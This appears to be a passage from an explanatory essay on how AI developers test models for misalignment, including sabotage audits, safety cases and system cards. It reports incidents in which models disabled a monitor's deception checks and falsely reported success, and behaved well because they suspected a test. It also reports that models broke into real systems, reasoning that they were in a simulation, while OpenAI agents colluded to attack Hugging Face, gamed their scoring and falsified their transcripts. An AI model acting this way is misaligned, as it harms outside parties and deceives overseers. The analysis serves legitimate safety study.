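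An AI agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

Without Bowman, the AI agent would have caught only one of the three models. It almost always noticed the sabotage when it scored a single conversation, but it left the evidence out of its overall reports on the other two. Their average scores didn't stand out either. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.1. All five models also misbehaved in other, erratic ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one, a model that had to repair a failing safety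 monitor switched off the monitor's deception checks and reported that it was working again.

Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with Anthropic's released models, which behave better than the two harmless ones did. The more serious limit is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them came close to hiding anyway. When it received an unauthorised request to release another AI model, it considered that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. A test that recorded only its actions would have passed it, but the auditors recognised the problem because they could read its written reasoning.

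### From test results to a verdict

Developers eventually have to use such results to decide whether to deploy a model. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include proofs but doesn't have to.

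Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends much more on the misalignment being absent than on the safeguards containing it.

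Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking this fault is absent: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the details of the training it actually used, and the alignment assessment of the finished models. It says each reason alone makes the fault "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if a single error wouldn't undermine them all.

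Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and an audit would expose four out of five faulty models without flagging a good one. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a fault to about 2%. Now suppose a faulty model usually recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, so the audit would expose only one in ten. A clean audit then lowers the chance only to about 9%.

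Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges this problem as a limit of its argument. Its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and may know more about how people monitor them. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

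Anthropic's Risk Report includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. A capable model may well find gaps in an argument, but if Claude models shared a fault and concealed it, this review would be unlikely to reveal it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside opinion for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

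Developers also publish a *system card* for each major model, reporting how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic refers readers to the August report for the reasons, so the rating relies partly on an argument written before the model's release.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits people had set. METR and another outside evaluator also tested it before release.

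When tested as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work. A model that does what its user asks can do better on legitimate work and worse on malicious requests. How much weight each result deserves depends on whose interests the model should serve, which is part of the claim about its goals.

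The alignment risk Anthropic reported rose over the summer even as the audit scores improved. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low". By September 1, the rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was "low". Between those dates, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

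Readers of a system card also depend on how careful the people who produce it are. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the card for its Astra model, resigned in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the culture of these companies. Robinson knew one of the companies well, so his view is evidence about how they work, but it doesn't show that any particular finding in the cards is false.

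### AI systems that correct other models

A parent model also has to fix the faults that its tests find. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had worked as an automated researcher on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. For all ten, Claude found changes to training that improved the scores without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during the research, and on models more than four times as large as those it had experimented on.

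For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic defines the gap as the difference between a model's original score and a perfect score. If a model started at 60 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap would raise its score to 94, and closing 20% would raise it to 68. The human figure comes from ideas that experienced researchers proposed, whereas Claude reached its result by testing and revising, so the comparison may partly reflect the number of attempts.

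These results are encouraging for faults that people can measure, but a perfect score means only that the benchmark detected no deception. The unseen tests make it less likely that Claude had just found a way to satisfy one benchmark, but people still had to decide what should count as deceptive. A model four times larger than the ones Claude practised on may also still be less capable than Claude, so the results don't yet show that an AI system can correct a successor more capable than itself.

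| Assessment | What AI does | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test with saboteurs | generates, scores and summarises the conversations | pursuit claim |
| Behavioural audit of Opus 5.5 | runs thousands of simulated scenarios | pursuit claim, and the goal claim for the conduct covered |
| Automated alignment research | proposes and tests remedies | pursuit claim, with the benchmark as the stated goal |
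| Tests of mathematics, science and coding | takes the tests | reasoning claim |
| Risk Report | reviews the finished argument | all three, through the harm that would follow if one were false |

AI is also doing a growing share of ordinary AI research. According to a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. But the company says in the Opus 5.5 card that the model is far from able to replace its research staff, and that it sees no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI.

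Both statements can be true. If all tasks take equal time, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But the company's reading of its measurements is open to dispute. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

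### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The incidents of 2026 show how models behaved in conditions nobody had planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each model was being tested on retrieving a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

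The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had decided that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

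Two experiments changed the company's view. In the first, researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

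Mythos 5 seems to have been able to read the evidence, but to have misread it when a correct reading would have meant giving up the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and pairs it with recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

This case is hard to place under just one of the three claims. The conclusion "this is a simulation" was false, so the reasoning claim failed, but it probably failed because of what the model was trying to do. The model resembles a financial adviser who misreads a company's accounts only when an accurate reading would cost him his commission. A harder exam wouldn't reveal the problem, because he would pass it. A proof in a formal system is valid or invalid regardless of what anyone wants, so reasoning is separate from goals in the tiling model, though it may not be in a trained network.

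The other cases were milder. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. When it discovered its mistake, it stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely.

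Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, but it has since added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the result is hard to apply to the real world.

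Mythos 5.1 behaves better than its predecessors and, according to its system card, is also better at novel mathematics and science. Anthropic suspects that changes to the training environments improved its conduct. It found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which supports that explanation over the idea that models behave better simply because they are more capable.

Anthropic also relied on AI to find out what had happened. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed one. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found no further cases as severe.

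Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's argument persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated. A parent model that reviews its successor's reasoning could accept a bad argument in the same way. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

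### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks, each supposedly in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

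Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and their attempts to learn how the scoring worked led to the attack. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. One agent later coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents took part in experiments that could have ruined their own scores, because the results would help the group.

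But the agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the first cheat would have worked. Because their reasoning was unsound, the agents spent days on complicated research to get around a check that didn't exist. With sounder reasoning they might never have attacked Hugging Face, but only because they would have cheated successfully on the first evening.

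The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relies on transcripts, as Bowman did, must be able to trust that they are genuine.

METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could remove non-public information. METR says it lost nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

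### Misconfigured tests, vague instructions or poor judgement

People are partly to blame for these incidents. Anthropic believes its four would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz discusses a list of criticisms that includes this letter. According to the list, Anthropic later backed away from the claim.

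The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but it explains much less of what they did there. Two of the models faced the same kind of mistake and evidence, but one stopped when it realised the systems were real, while the other kept finding reasons to continue. Even for the model that stopped, stopping may have been luck, given how it behaved in the reruns.

Vague instructions are a better explanation in some cases. None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems the model could attack, and Opus 4.7 responded when researchers made the lack of permission clearer. A person hired to test a company's security would normally get a written list of permitted targets and would be expected to ask if they didn't, but Opus 4.7 hardly ever questioned its assumption. At OpenAI, agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, so clearer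 instructions might not have been enough.

The remaining explanations are poor judgement or a drive to finish the task that overrides everything else. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The agents at OpenAI did work together and tried to hide things, but they did so to get a passing score. Neither investigation found a secret long-term plan. A successor could be dangerous without one if it pursued an ordinary assignment with enough skill and too little regard for anything the assignment left out.

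Early accounts of motive have also been unreliable. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder, but METR concluded a month later that they did so mainly to understand the scorer. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers. It has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, for the most serious ones, to investigate the motives and the training that produced them.

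Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of biased reasoning and found no definite cause. The behaviour appeared during training runs but didn't become more common as they went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding it. METR is now investigating the four Claude incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information.
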